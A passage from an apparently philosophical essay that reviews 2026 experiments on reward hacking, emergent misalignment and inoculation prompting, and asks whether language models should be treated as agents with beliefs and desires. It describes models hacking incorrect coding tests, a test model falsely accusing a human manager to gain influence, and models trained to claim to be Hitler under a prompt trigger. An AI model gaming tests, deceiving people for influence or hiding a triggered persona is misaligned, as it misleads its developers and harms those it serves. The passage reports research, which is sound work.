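One explanation for this is that the instruction changes what the hack implies about the character of whoever does it, since cheating on a test suggests dishonesty if it breaks the rules but obedience if it's permitted. The other is that the instruction had already made the model more likely to hack, so training changed it less. The first explanation treats the trained model as an agent, while the second needs only the loss and the parameters. Both predict that inoculation will work, so its success doesn't favour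 either.

### Results from 2026

Researchers have since repeated these experiments with models that anyone can download. The results are mixed.

| Study | Models | Did hacking lead to broad misalignment? | Did inoculation help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Anthropic's own | Yes | Yes |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3, GPT-OSS | Sometimes | Not clearly |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS | No | They tried the reverse |
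| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 | Yes | Yes |

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK's AI Security Institute found that their models learned to hack fairly reliably but didn't reliably become misaligned. In one test, an AI assistant at a trading firm can increase its influence by falsely accusing a human manager of breaking the rules. One model did this in 65% of trials, but most of the other misalignment rates were far lower. They tried inoculation on a single small model, training it once with each instruction. Some of the highest misalignment rates came from the inoculated versions.

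Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no misalignment beyond hacking. They think their models learned a set of tricks and a slight preference for using them, rather than a general desire for reward. A model with a strong desire for reward would presumably have kept looking for ways to get it, but in unfamiliar tasks these models often tried one exploit and stopped, even when a little searching would have revealed an easy way to get a high score.

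They also tried inoculation in reverse, telling the model during training that hacking was evil and that it must never do it, while still rewarding it for hacking. If a forbidden hack suggests a bad character, this should have made the model worse in other ways. The hacking rate fell briefly and then recovered, and scores on the misalignment tests hardly changed.

Jose and Stastny's experiment is the most informative of these for anyone who wants to explain models by their beliefs. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail. Over five training runs, models that learned to hack without inoculation had average misalignment scores between 0.25 and 0.36. Inoculated models scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

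The researchers then tried to give a model the same permission in the form of a belief. Before the reward-based training, they trained it on about 56,000 invented documents explaining that hacking helps developers find and fix flaws in their tests. Afterwards the model spoke well of hacking, defended it in debate and approved of its own hacks. By the ordinary standards of the intentional stance, it believed that hacking was acceptable, so it should have responded to training as the inoculated models did. Instead, after learning to hack, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 in four runs, worse than every model trained without these documents.

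Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents may have strengthened an existing link between hacking and misbehaviour instead of breaking it. In another experiment, documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, a link the model hadn't made before. After the model learned to hack, the reasons it gave appealed to consequences much more often. So its professed attitude to hacking was a poor guide to how training would change it, while the associations it had picked up from text seem to have mattered a good deal.

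Godfrey-Smith asked for a comparison of good and bad results. Thinking of the model as someone with a character fits the success of inoculation, but it led to wrong predictions about the documents and the emphatic prohibition. The evidence for both failures comes from only a few models, and the researchers say larger document collections or longer training might have given different results.

### A model that changes with the prompt

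Inoculation may also hide a tendency instead of preventing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on a set of examples that included 90 harmless-looking answers drawn from Hitler's life, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Without inoculation, the model said it was Hitler in 31% of replies when a question used the same unusual format as those examples. They then trained ten models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of these said they were Hitler in at most 1% of replies when the instruction was absent.

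When the researchers put the instruction back, the rate rose to nearly 100%. Some models also claimed to be Hitler when instructed to be funny while roleplaying, and even when instructed never to adopt unexpected characters. The training seems to have tied the behaviour to a certain kind of prompt.

These were cases of learning from examples, and reward-based training may be safer because the model learns from its own attempts. In a closer test, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, together with an instruction to give wrong answers. When the instruction was present, the model later gave misaligned replies to 11.6% of unrelated questions if it had written the training answers itself, and to 21.6% if another model had written them. Only the model trained on its own answers behaved well when the prompt resembled the instruction without matching it.

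Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain its behaviour, which is close to Dennett's own view. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman applied this approach to chatbots in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). Interpretationists infer a model's desires from what it does across many situations, including ones that never came up in training. They have no reason to assume that it wants whatever earned it reward, just as Bennett did not assume that an animal wants whatever its ancestors evolved to catch.

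Other philosophers have used the same approach to ask whether language models have desires at all. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider the view that models only pass on human writing, as photocopiers do, so that even their new sentences inherit their meaning from people. They think this view has difficulty explaining cases where a model invents a name for something new, and that an interpretationist could explain such cases by attributing beliefs and intentions to the model. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine what models represent internally and whether they are consistently disposed to act in certain ways. They find the evidence about action inconclusive.

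The inoculated models show why steady dispositions matter. If a model is helpful under one instruction and claims to be Hitler under another that differs by a few words, no single set of desires predicts both well. Saying that it pursues one goal in a very roundabout way would fit any behaviour we found, as with Wilson's tolerant plant. It is better to follow Okasha's condition and treat the model as an agent only across the range of prompts where its behaviour is coherent, and to establish that range by experiment.
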